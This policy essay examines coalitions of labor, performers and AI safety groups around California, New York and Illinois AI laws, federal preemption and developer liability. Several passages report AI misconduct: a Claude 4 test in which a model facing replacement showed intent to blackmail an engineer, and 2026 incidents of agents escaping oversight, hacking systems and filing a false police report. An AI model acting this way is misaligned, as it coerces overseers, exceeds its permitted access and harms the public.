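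Unions and artists played no visible part at first. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), the transcript of an April 23 hearing, records two main witnesses in favor, both from groups that had sponsored the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, now usually called Encode, warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action talked about concentrated power. She said Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialized chips, while Stanford's main AI lab had 68. She wanted the state to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill proposed, so that academics could do research that companies wouldn't pay for.

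Representatives of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and FLI then added their support, as did a startup founder. No union or artists' group spoke. Scott Wilk, the committee's vice chair, now supported the bill. He had abstained in an earlier committee because he found the subject too difficult, but had since read about AI and would now "rather err on the side of safety than innovation". This was only one of several hearings, and unions may have been lobbying elsewhere, but safety groups apparently won at least one vote without them.

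Performers joined in September, after both houses had passed SB 1047. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* describes the letter that SAG-AFTRA sent to Governor Newsom. The union listed disasters that developers would have to guard against, including bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. But the harms it cited from its members' own experience were deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, which the bill would not have addressed. It called the bill "a measured first step". Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, similarly saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold Big Tech accountable. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), with nearly 2 million members, also supported the bill.

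On September 24, more than 125 people from film, television and music published a letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* names J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal among them. The signatories thanked Newsom for signing the bills on digital replicas the week before, and asked him to sign this one too because it was "about protecting everyone". They also reminded him, "We voted for you." According to The Verge, SAG-AFTRA's president, chief negotiator, secretary-treasurer and 12 members of its national board signed.

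The timing suggests that SAG-AFTRA wasn't supporting SB 1047 just to gain allies for the replica bills. Those bills were still awaiting Newsom's decision when the union first wrote to him. By September 24 it had won them, and its leaders were still using their goodwill to support SB 1047, which offered actors no particular benefit. Secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher asked Newsom to sign "this one for humanity and his legacy". But the union no longer had much to bargain with, and Newsom could veto SB 1047 and still say that he had protected performers.

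Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". Elon Musk and the unions wanted him to sign it, while Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and the progressive congressman Ro Khanna opposed it. He vetoed the bill within a week of the Hollywood letter.

In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. A union could have made the same complaint. A broader bill with workplace rules seems unlikely to have done better, though, because a year later Newsom vetoed the state labor federation's bill on automated firing, which was entirely about critical decisions.

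### SB 53

Wiener's next bill required much less, and this time labor groups supported it before the final votes. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists 56 supporters, including Encode three times under slightly different names. Three of the supporters are labor organizations: the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a district council of ironworkers. The list also includes the Existential Risk Observatory, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, FLI and Anthropic.

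SAG-AFTRA helped lead the public campaign for SB 1047, but neither it nor any other performers' or artists' organization registered support for the bill's successor at this hearing. SAG-AFTRA's reasons are not public, and its absence may mean very little. It isn't among the opponents either, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

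Wiener had narrowed the bill a good deal by then, to meet opponents' objections:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The strictest duties now applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They send summaries to the state in confidence.
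- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.

The loss of whistleblower protection for contractors should have bothered the unions most. AI companies hire outside specialists, called red-teamers, to try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a contract red-teamer and an employee both discover that a model will help someone make a nerve agent. SB 53 can protect the employee who reports it, provided that assessing or managing such risks is part of the job, but it doesn't protect the contractor. Unions and safety advocates both want protection for whistleblowers, but their joint support wasn't enough to keep contractors covered.

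SB 53's section on CalCompute does give labor three seats on the 14-member consortium that is to design the cluster. The Speaker of the Assembly fills them from "impacted workforce labor organizations". The consortium's report must also consider how CalCompute could give priority to the state's existing public employees, which a union of public workers would want. But the consortium only draws up a plan, and only if the Legislature provides the money. It has no authority over how OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model. SB 1047 had also proposed a CalCompute consortium, so the seats may not have been a reward for supporting SB 53.

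The last public push for SB 53 came on September 24, 2025, exactly a year after the Hollywood letter, when Encode (2025) and 22 other organizations wrote to Newsom. Most of them work on children's safety, youth advocacy or privacy, and none is a union or an artists' group. They compared AI with social media and argued that whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Facebook, could have come forward sooner if SB 53's protections had existed fifteen years earlier. They did not mention jobs or copied work. Newsom signed the bill that month.

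Newsom vetoed the bill that film stars backed and signed SB 53, which did not have their support. The bills were too different to show that the stars' support hurt. SB 53 followed recommendations from experts Newsom had appointed after his veto. Anthropic, a frontier developer, also endorsed it, and wrote in its letter of support that the requirements would formalize practices it and others "already follow", so requiring them took little political courage.

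### New York and Illinois

In New York, a union leader argued for an AI safety bill almost entirely in safety advocates' terms. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in spring 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. In November, Bores and Spence (2025) urged her to sign it in an op-ed, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*. Alex Bores sponsored the bill in the State Assembly, and Wayne Spence is president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state employees. The state AFL-CIO posted the op-ed on its website.

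They wrote that AI companies had released models that can help to develop "biohazards and viruses", and that the potential for catastrophic harm undermines the duty of anyone in public service. They did not mention layoffs, surveillance or bargaining. The piece sounds like a union's because it compares frontier testing to asbestos and lead inspections on building sites, which union members already think of as ordinary safety rules. That seems a good way to explain the testing to people who have never heard of it.

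Their claim that AI systems in experiments "often threaten" engineers to avoid being shut down is too strong. The best-known case, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes, came from a test of Claude 4. Researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model showed an intent to blackmail him. The result is alarming, but the researchers had set up the scenario to see whether the model would do this, so the test doesn't show that such threats are frequent.

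Dance/NYC, which serves the city's dancers, supported the act for a different reason. Its *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) argued that dancers need protection from "theft and replacement" and that the RAISE Act would lay the groundwork for stronger laws later. The act itself offers dancers no such protection, so those who emailed the governor at Dance/NYC's request are still waiting for it, while Spence could be content once Hochul signed. Safety groups that accept this kind of help should probably expect a request for help with the next bill.

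Hochul signed the act in December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that industry lobbyists had first negotiated changes to bring it closer to SB 53. The legislature's bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which the final law cut to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a stricter reporting rule, which gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The law also creates an oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services.

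Bores credited the outcome to negotiations between himself, his Senate co-sponsor and Hochul. A union of Hochul's employees wanted the act, which may have helped, but no public account of the talks shows that it did.

Illinois went further by requiring independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Wiener had to give up that requirement in California. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws, with the same focus on large-scale harms such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

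It is unclear what part, if any, unions or artists played in this. Some Illinois unions were fighting proposed standards for data centers that same spring. Frontier safety laws have met less union opposition than limits on construction, possibly because auditing a model's safety tests doesn't take work away from people who build data centers.

### Two letters to Congress

Support between unions and safety groups has been less balanced in Washington. In spring 2026, 40 organizations sent a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of any federal AI law (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The institute, a left-leaning think tank, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety rules, signed the letter. FLI added its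 name by May 7, after the letter had gone to Congress.

On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate about catastrophic risk. They cited warnings from whistleblowers and incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. No union or artists' group signed the letter, which ARI (2026) published.

| | Letter on workers, spring 2026 | Letter on catastrophic risk, September 2026 |
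|---|---|---|
| Main request | A federal law focused on workers' rights and livelihoods | Binding safety standards set by government, with independent audits |
| Position on state laws | Federal law should be a floor | Federal law should be a floor |
| Unions | AFL-CIO, AFT, SEIU, Communications Workers of America, Writers Guild of America West and others | None |
| Safety groups | ARI, Encode, FLI | ARI, Encode, FLI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others |
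| Extinction or mass casualties | Not mentioned | The main subject |
| Jobs | The main subject | Not mentioned |

Only four organizations signed both: the safety groups ARI, Encode and FLI, and the consumer group Public Citizen. The three safety groups signed in support of workers, but no union signed in support of AI safety.

The support looks one-sided, but there are innocent explanations. The September letter responded to recent events, so its organizers may have been in a hurry, and a large union can take weeks to approve a text. The organizers may not have asked any unions to sign. The AFL-CIO would also have had to consider its building trades members, though binding standards for models wouldn't stop construction work. The AFT's absence is the most surprising, because its president, Weingarten, was warning about rogue AI that same month.

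The letter gave unions little reason to join. It described its requests as the minimum to expect from a federal framework, but left out whistleblower protection, which it mentioned only near the end as one of several other measures that deserve attention. Including that protection in the minimum and extending it to contractors would have given unions something for their own members. It would also have fitted the subject, since whistleblowers were part of the reason for the letter.

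FLI's gesture also committed it to little. The signatories of the workers' letter endorsed no particular bill, and FLI joined after the letter was delivered. It would mean more if FLI sent lobbyists to help with a bill on workplace surveillance, or if the AFL-CIO sent some to help with a bill on model testing.

### Keeping state laws alive

The only federal demand in both letters is that Congress leave states free to go further. It also has the longest record of joint work. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized a letter against the moratorium, and the American Federation of Musicians, the AFT and the Alphabet Workers Union signed it.

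NCLC's *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025), the copy that the National Consumer Law Center keeps, lists harms in a single sentence ranging from rent-setting algorithms and civil rights violations to cyberattacks and "the production of biological weapons". A musician could sign because of cloned voices and a biosecurity researcher because of pathogens. They did not have to agree on which problem came first, because the letter only asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws.

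State lawmakers also opposed the moratorium, and no union or safety group had to recruit them. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led a letter from 260 lawmakers, representing every state, which Encode applauded. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. More than 250 organizations objected, including SAG-AFTRA, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Their letter repeated the sentence about biological weapons. Members of Congress also opposed the plan. Matsui (2025), in *Letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order*, complained of an attempt to "quietly jam through" an idea that had already lost. Congress again declined to pass the ban, and Trump issued his executive order in December.

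On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for a national AI law that would override state rules. The framework also called for federal legislation against the abuse of digital replicas, and would leave disputes about training on copyrighted work to the courts. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* reports that the performers' union praised the parts on replicas and creative work. SAG-AFTRA also urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people control over replicas of themselves, but its statement, as quoted by TheWrap, doesn't mention overriding state rules.

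Only four months earlier, SAG-AFTRA had asked Congress to leave state laws alone. Its position makes sense for actors, because a national replica law would cover performers in states that have none, and California's laws do little for someone working in Georgia. But the same framework could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Writers Guild of America West signed the spring letter on workers, which criticized the framework for severely limiting what states could do.

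Anton Leicht warned that larger partners will trade safety provisions away, and this is close to the first real test of that warning. The White House put performers' central demand in the same package as a threat to state safety laws, and SAG-AFTRA welcomed the package. That isn't quite what Leicht described, because the union didn't bargain away a safety clause in a bill it shared with safety advocates. Supporting a framework is also less binding than supporting a bill, and the union might still object to preemption once Congress writes the text. But anyone who wants to split the coalition against preemption can now see a fairly good way to do it, which is to pair preemption with something a member of the coalition wants.

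Other unions continued to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would freeze state regulation for three years. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) names SEIU among the groups against it. The signatory list on the website of Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, also includes the Communications Workers of America, Chorus America and a relief fund for craft artists.

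Companies complain that state laws impose a patchwork of different duties. The signatories answered in their letter that the few states with such laws had deliberately harmonized them. In New York, this was largely because industry lobbyists had pushed for the RAISE Act to match SB 53 and got most of what they wanted. Their changes weakened the act, which was a defeat for its supporters, but making the two laws similar also weakened the industry's best argument for overriding the act.

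### Campaign money

By the summer, the groups were also trying to influence congressional elections. The Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums, started in June with money from tech employees, unions and parents. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reports that it had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. Its founders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are Democratic operatives. In *Who we are*, the committee describes its members as a "big tent" of parents, AI safety researchers, union members worried about their jobs, and progressives with a long record of fighting corporate power. It may be the closest yet to the broad coalition that Alex McCoy wants.

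On October 7, the committee announced its first general election ads, a $1.2 million campaign against three candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry's network. The candidates were Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, who faced a democratic socialist (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

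The same day, a group called Guardrails Action published a list of demands for candidates. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that the list came with a threat of "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who did not commit to safety regulations. That threat is the kind of power McCoy had in mind, and senators face no such consequence from a letter.

But making threats strains a coalition more than signing letters does. A union might agree with every demand about AI and still need Gomez's vote on pensions or the minimum wage. Safety researchers who hope to persuade Republicans may not want to belong to a group that lists "progressives" among its members. The $1.2 million across three races is also small compared with Leading the Future's budget.

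In the most striking setback for Leading the Future, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation after pressure from tech workers. That is about five times what the Guardrails Alliance had when it started. Most of these workers have no union, but they had an employer who needed them, which Hollywood's signatories lacked in 2024. This modestly supports the idea of organizing inside AI companies, though persuading one executive to withdraw a donation is a much smaller step than persuading a company to delay a model.

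### What union and artist support changed

It is hard to show that unions or artists added or saved any safety requirement in these state laws. In California and New York, the bills became weaker after labor endorsed them, and where the reasons are public, the changes addressed industry objections. Illinois required audits, but nobody has shown that labor was responsible.

The case for their influence is stronger on preemption. Opponents of a ban on state laws had to persuade legislators from both parties and many states that their own constituents would object, and a list that includes teachers, musicians and parents is useful for that. Safety groups could not have produced such a list on their own. But the ban lost by 99 votes to 1, so it would have failed even without the efforts of most of its opponents. Their effect on the defense bill a few months later may have been larger, since that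 fight seems to have been closer, but it is hard to judge because negotiations over defense bills happen mostly in private.

Much of the rest cannot be known from the public record. Lists of supporters don't distinguish a union that spent weeks lobbying from one that filled in a form, so they don't show whether SEIU California called any undecided legislators about SB 53. Newsom's remark about the last person on the call suggests that private conversations matter most, but he hasn't said who that person was. It is also impossible to test whether SB 53 would have passed without the labor federation, though its 37 to 0 vote in the Senate suggests that it would have.

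Unions have supported laws about catastrophe when a sponsor brought them a specific bill. The labor federation did so in California, as did Spence in New York, and SAG-AFTRA's leaders did so when they had nothing left to gain from Newsom on replicas. None of those bills required union members to give anything up, though. SB 53 doesn't take work away from ironworkers, but a pause on training frontier models might mean they don't get to build the next data center.

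## Developer liability as common ground

All three groups have asked for AI developers to pay for the harm their systems cause, a measure that costs most union members nothing. The AFL-CIO lists legal liability as one of its eight priorities. Performers want to sue companies that digitally clone them, and safety advocates want developers to weigh the cost of a disaster before they release a model. The groups do not have to agree on which harm matters most, because each victim can bring a separate case.

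### When a company has to pay

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. A developer that skipped a standard safety test would probably be negligent, while one that ran every sensible test and still missed the problem would not. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it did everything right. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

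Product liability is the law on goods that hurt people, and it draws on both rules. People can sue over a dangerous design, a manufacturing flaw or a missing warning, whether or not they bought the product. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. Developers can argue that it is a service, or that its output is speech.

Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under it, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of an accident times the size of the loss.

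### How liability changes a company's choices

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. (All the numbers are invented.) The expected loss is $10 million a year. Extra testing would cost $4 million a year and cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, which would reduce the expected loss to $2 million a year. The testing would prevent $8 million of expected harm for $4 million, so the developer ought to do it.

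Whether it does depends on how much of the loss it expects to pay:

| Situation | Yearly cost without testing | Yearly cost with testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $4 million | Skip the tests |
| Strict liability, company can pay in full | $10 million | $6 million | Test |
| Same, but victims win only one case in three | $3.3 million | $4.7 million | Skip the tests |
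| Strict liability, company has only $1 billion | $1 million | $4.2 million | Skip the tests |

In the third row, victims might lose their case because they can't prove which model the attacker used. In the last row, the company can't lose more than it owns, so to its shareholders a $10 billion disaster is no worse than a $1 billion one. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Here the testing would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $5 billion to lose.

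A company with enough money would also test under a negligence rule, because skipping a $4 million precaution that prevents $8 million of harm is negligent under Hand's formula. But once the company has tested, it owes nothing for the remaining $2 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it would have to pay for that harm too, so it may decide not to release a model that earns too little to cover the risk.

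Liability deters unauthorized voice cloning more easily. Say a license costs $2,000, and one cloned actor in ten finds out, sues and wins $25,000. Cloning without permission then costs the company $2,500 on average, so it buys the license. If the law capped awards at $10,000, the average would fall to $1,000 and the company would clone the voice without a license. Almost any company can pay awards of this size, so the size of the award and the chance of being caught matter more than the company's wealth.

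### What each group wants covered

Safety advocates mainly want developer liability to cover mass deaths and enormous property damage. Performers want it to cover lost income and lost control over their own voices and faces, which can justify a claim even if nobody is physically hurt. Copyright claims over training data are a separate matter.

Unions have a less obvious reason to support developer liability. In most of the United States, an employee hurt at work gets workers' compensation but generally can't sue her employer for negligence, though she can sue the maker of a defective machine. If an AI model counts as a product, a warehouse worker injured by an AI-guided robot could sue the model's developer.

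Developer liability helps less with complaints about how employers use AI. The Economic Policy Institute's letter to Congress concentrates on these, including discrimination and invasions of privacy. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants may be defective, but an employer could also cause the problem by choosing bad criteria. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* describes a 2024 National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 registered nurses, in which over 60 percent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Those nurses would presumably want both the hospital and the developer to answer for a bad tool.

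Suing over a job lost to AI is even harder. A model that does an illustrator's work well isn't defective, so the illustrator it replaces has no product liability claim.

### SB 1047 and the Declaration

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, had the liability terms closest to what safety advocates want. Governor Newsom vetoed it that year. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would have been a serious crime.

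Only the state attorney general could have sued under the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, a fiftieth of the $500 million in damage that made a cyberattack a critical harm. The attorney general could also seek damages, which would have mattered far more than the penalty in a real disaster.

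The bill also partly addressed the judgment-proof problem. If a developer had split itself into several companies to avoid paying, courts could have made the affiliates pay. The bill would also have voided contract terms that waived liability or shifted it to customers.

SAG-AFTRA and the SEIU supported SB 1047 with these terms in it, as did Encode and FLI. MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024) quotes the Hollywood signatories on "the dazzling potential of AI to be used for good", so at least some supporters of liability were hopeful about the technology.

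SB 53, which California passed instead, dropped liability for harm. Under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what it must, misleads the public about its risks, or breaks its own safety framework. A developer that follows a weak framework and causes a disaster owes nothing under these provisions, so its victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

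*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which SAG-AFTRA, the AFT and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed alongside FLI and Encode, calls for much broader liability. Developers and companies that deploy AI would be liable for defects, inadequate safety controls, and misrepresenting what a system can do. The deadline for suing would allow for harms that emerge slowly. Anyone who deploys an AI system would also be barred from escaping responsibility by blaming the system, which would help a worker whose manager says the software fired her.

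The Declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. In a poll on its website, 72 percent of likely voters said AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. That figure doesn't show whether voters prefer negligence or strict liability, or who they think should be able to sue.

### The AI LEAD Act and the NO FAKES Act

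Two U.S. federal bills would turn parts of this into law. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. A developer would be liable for a careless design, a missing warning or a broken promise about what the product does. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, including when someone misused it in a foreseeable way.

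To win a case about careless design, a victim would usually have to show that the developer could have chosen a reasonable, safer design. That could be difficult for someone with no access to the model. But a court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects normally cause. The bill's definition of "design" also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which should please safety advocates because a developer couldn't avoid a claim by arguing that it never meant the model to be good at hacking.

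The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so an actor might be able to use the bill against a company whose voice generator did not check for consent. She would have to persuade a court that the missing check was a design defect.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists 12 endorsers, including Encode but no union or creators' guild. Most of the others are groups for parents, children's safety or victims of technology, which fits the senators' main argument that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' deaths. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, also endorsed the bill. Its members would earn fees from the resulting lawsuits. Its chief executive said the bill would let victims go "in front of a judge and jury", according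 to the committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, is much narrower. It would let people sue over unauthorized digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA and the record industry have campaigned for it, and OpenAI and YouTube have endorsed it. Technology companies may accept it partly because it targets tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorized replicas, which probably excludes general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The act would also give online platforms a safe harbor, which protects them from damages if they follow certain rules, such as removing a replica after a complaint.

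Some states have already acted. New York's Fashion Workers Act, for example, gives fashion models control over digital replicas of themselves. "In the Face-Off Against AI, Funders Need to Have Workers' Backs," in *The Chronicle of Philanthropy*, credits the Model Alliance, a nonprofit with funding from the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, with helping to pass it. But neither that law nor the NO FAKES Act would address an AI model that helps someone build a weapon.

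### Where the agreement ends

The groups' differences show in the details of these texts:

| Text | Who could sue | Limits on what a company pays |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State attorney general | Penalties tied to training cost; no fixed cap on damages |
| SB 53 (law) | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| AI LEAD Act | U.S. and state attorneys general, individuals, classes of individuals | No cap on damages |
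| NO FAKES Act | The person copied, or whoever holds the rights | Safe harbor for platforms that follow its rules |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Not specified | Not specified |

An attorney general is well placed to sue over catastrophic risks, because the state can act on an imminent threat before anyone is hurt. Actors and nurses have less reason to rely on an attorney general, since an elected official may have no interest in a single cloned voice or misdiagnosis. The U.S. Senate bill gives individuals the right to sue, but they would have to show that the product had already harmed them. The bill doesn't list unions among those who may sue, so a union would apparently have to organize its members into a class action.

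Safe harbors are another likely source of conflict. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI LEAD Act would have let a developer escape liability just by following safety rules, although a court could count compliance in the developer's favor. Companies would like a firmer guarantee. Creators have reason to be wary of one because of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. In March 2026, Gordon-Levitt published a discussion in *Joe's Journal* of that law and of how to hold big technology companies accountable.

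Unions might object most to how the U.S. Senate bill treats companies that use AI. An employer or hospital would be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss it from the case on request, if the developer was in court and able to pay. A hospital that bought a poor triage tool and ignored its nurses' warnings might be dismissed, though it could still face a malpractice claim. This suits safety advocates who want pressure on developers, but unions bargain with employers and want pressure on them too.

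### What the industry objects to

Business groups complained about liability throughout the fight over SB 1047. At the April 2024 hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce said developers would be liable for failing to block "any and all conceivably harmful uses", even after outsiders had jailbroken a model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). He warned that uncertainty and legal costs would discourage innovation and could stop Californians from building AI to defend against dangerous models from elsewhere. He also raised the bill's effect on open-source developers, who can't control what others do with a model after its release.

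Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that "we're not asking for perfection" and that no test could reduce risk to zero. The bill's text supports him, because a developer that took reasonable care would have met its duty even if someone got past the safeguards. A California Assembly committee added in its analysis that the requirements were not onerous and applied only to very expensive models.

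Golombek also complained that terms in the bill such as "hazardous capability" were vague. The version the legislature later passed relied on "reasonable care", which is vague too. Until courts have decided some cases, a developer can't be sure how much testing is enough, and the first few defendants will learn that they did too little only when they lose in court. Doctors and carmakers face similar uncertainty, but they have decades of rulings to go by. Published standards for testing would help without giving companies full immunity.

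The AI LEAD Act has met similar resistance. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that it and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. The senators say in their summary that the act doesn't prescribe how to build a system and leaves companies free to innovate. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, so they couldn't undercut American companies simply by staying out of legal reach, though collecting money from them might still be difficult.

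The most specific complaint is that the act would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even over earlier harm. The National Law Review notes that this could raise questions of fairness and due process. A company can no longer do pre-release testing on a model it released two years ago. Safety advocates would lose little by dropping this provision, since liability changes only future decisions, but its loss would matter a great deal to the families of teenagers who have already died.

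### Damage too large to pay for

Safety advocates can't rely on damages for the disasters they fear most, since nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

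Under the U.S. Senate bill, if a developer were insolvent, a company that deployed its model could have to pay in its place. That would encourage customers to choose developers with money or insurance. But a hospital couldn't pay for $10 billion in damage from a cyberattack either, and the risk might deter small businesses from using AI that is mostly harmless.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for accidents that came close to being much worse. In the worked example, the company with $1 billion escapes $9 million of the $10 million yearly expected loss. The same weakness might also cause a minor accident about once every 50 years, and testing might make both kinds of accident rarer by the same proportion. If so, adding $450 million in punitive damages for each minor accident would make up the missing $9 million a year, and the company could afford to pay it. Courts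 might be reluctant to award so much for a small accident. SB 1047 allowed punitive damages only under California's usual rule, which requires malice, fraud or oppression, so a developer that was merely careless wouldn't have had to pay them.

Criminal penalties for executives, as in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, don't depend on a company's ability to pay. They might deter an executive who thinks a disaster is likely, but probably not one who sincerely believes the model is safe. For the worst risks, safety advocates still need rules that apply before release, such as audits. Performers don't have this problem, and might be satisfied with a good liability law alone.

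### The November 2026 lawsuit

Four nonprofits have tried another way around the problem by asking a court to stop the companies before a catastrophe. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the four as online safety and consumer advocates, and none is a union or a creators' group. All but the Irreplaceable Education Fund are listed as endorsers of the Declaration, so the suit grew partly out of the same network, but without its labor members.

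The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to seek court orders but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
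- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners cite warnings by the companies' own leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite incidents in which they say AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

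California lets private parties use this law only if they have lost money or property, which is an early obstacle for the plaintiffs. According to Swenson, they argue that they had to divert resources to deal with the threat. A company whose computers an AI agent had broken into could point to a more direct loss. The hacking claims also seem easier to prove than the claim that superintelligence is unlawful, and a judge could forbid the hacking without forbidding superintelligence. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are cautious about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster that hasn't happened.

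State governments are better placed to try, and some have. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, then asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion is pending. OpenAI said afterward that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal, though it also had other reasons to pause after that summer's hacking incidents. In October, eight more states filed coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They want financial penalties, as well as an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. A case about harm to teenagers can therefore include a demand about loss of control, even when no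 safety group is a plaintiff.

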